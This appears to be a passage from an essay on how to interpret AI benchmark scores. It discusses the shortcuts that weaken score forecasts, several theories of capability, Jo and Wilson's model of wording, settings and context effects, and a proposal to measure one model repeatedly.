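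Forecasts are weakest as evidence against shortcuts. If all the models use the same shortcut on a benchmark, a formula fitted to their scores will predict the next model's score very well. The formula would fail only on questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, like those BERT got wrong, and such questions are rare in ordinary benchmarks.

### A score needs a theory of capability

Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a benchmark score is evidence of capability only if we assume a theory of what capability is. Most evaluations implicitly use the simplest theory, that a model's capability is its average score apart from random error. Item response models are based on a different theory, under which two AI models with the same average score can receive different ability estimates if they got different questions right.

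A third theory replaces degrees of ability with a list of skills that a model either has or lacks. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. Suppose a model with the necessary skills still answers incorrectly 10 per cent of the time, and one without them guesses correctly 20 per cent of the time. A model that can only add then has a 20 per cent chance of answering correctly. If either skill were enough, its chance would be 90 per cent. Jo and Wilson don't think any theory is best for every purpose, but they want evaluators to state which one they use.

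They also point out that all these theories came from research on people and treat errors as random. AI models often fail systematically, depending on how a question is worded or what else is in the prompt. Jo and Wilson therefore add terms to the simplest theory:

score on a question = capability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

Wording effects might average out over all the natural ways to ask a question, but a benchmark normally uses only one. If the old and new benchmarks share a style that suits some models, a formula can forecast the effect of that style along with the capability, and nobody would notice from the forecasts. Testing the same forecasts on reworded questions would help separate the two.

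Researchers could also measure one model repeatedly, without changing its parameters, by varying the wording of the questions, the context and the time allowed for reasoning, and recording how its scores on several benchmarks change. Borsboom and colleagues suggest that moods and arousal may vary within a person along the same dimension that separates people. If a model's scores rose and fell together, in the proportions found between models, the model would show comparable variation. If they didn't, a realist could still say that the parameters fix the ability and only its use varies. Testing that claim would require changing the parameters.
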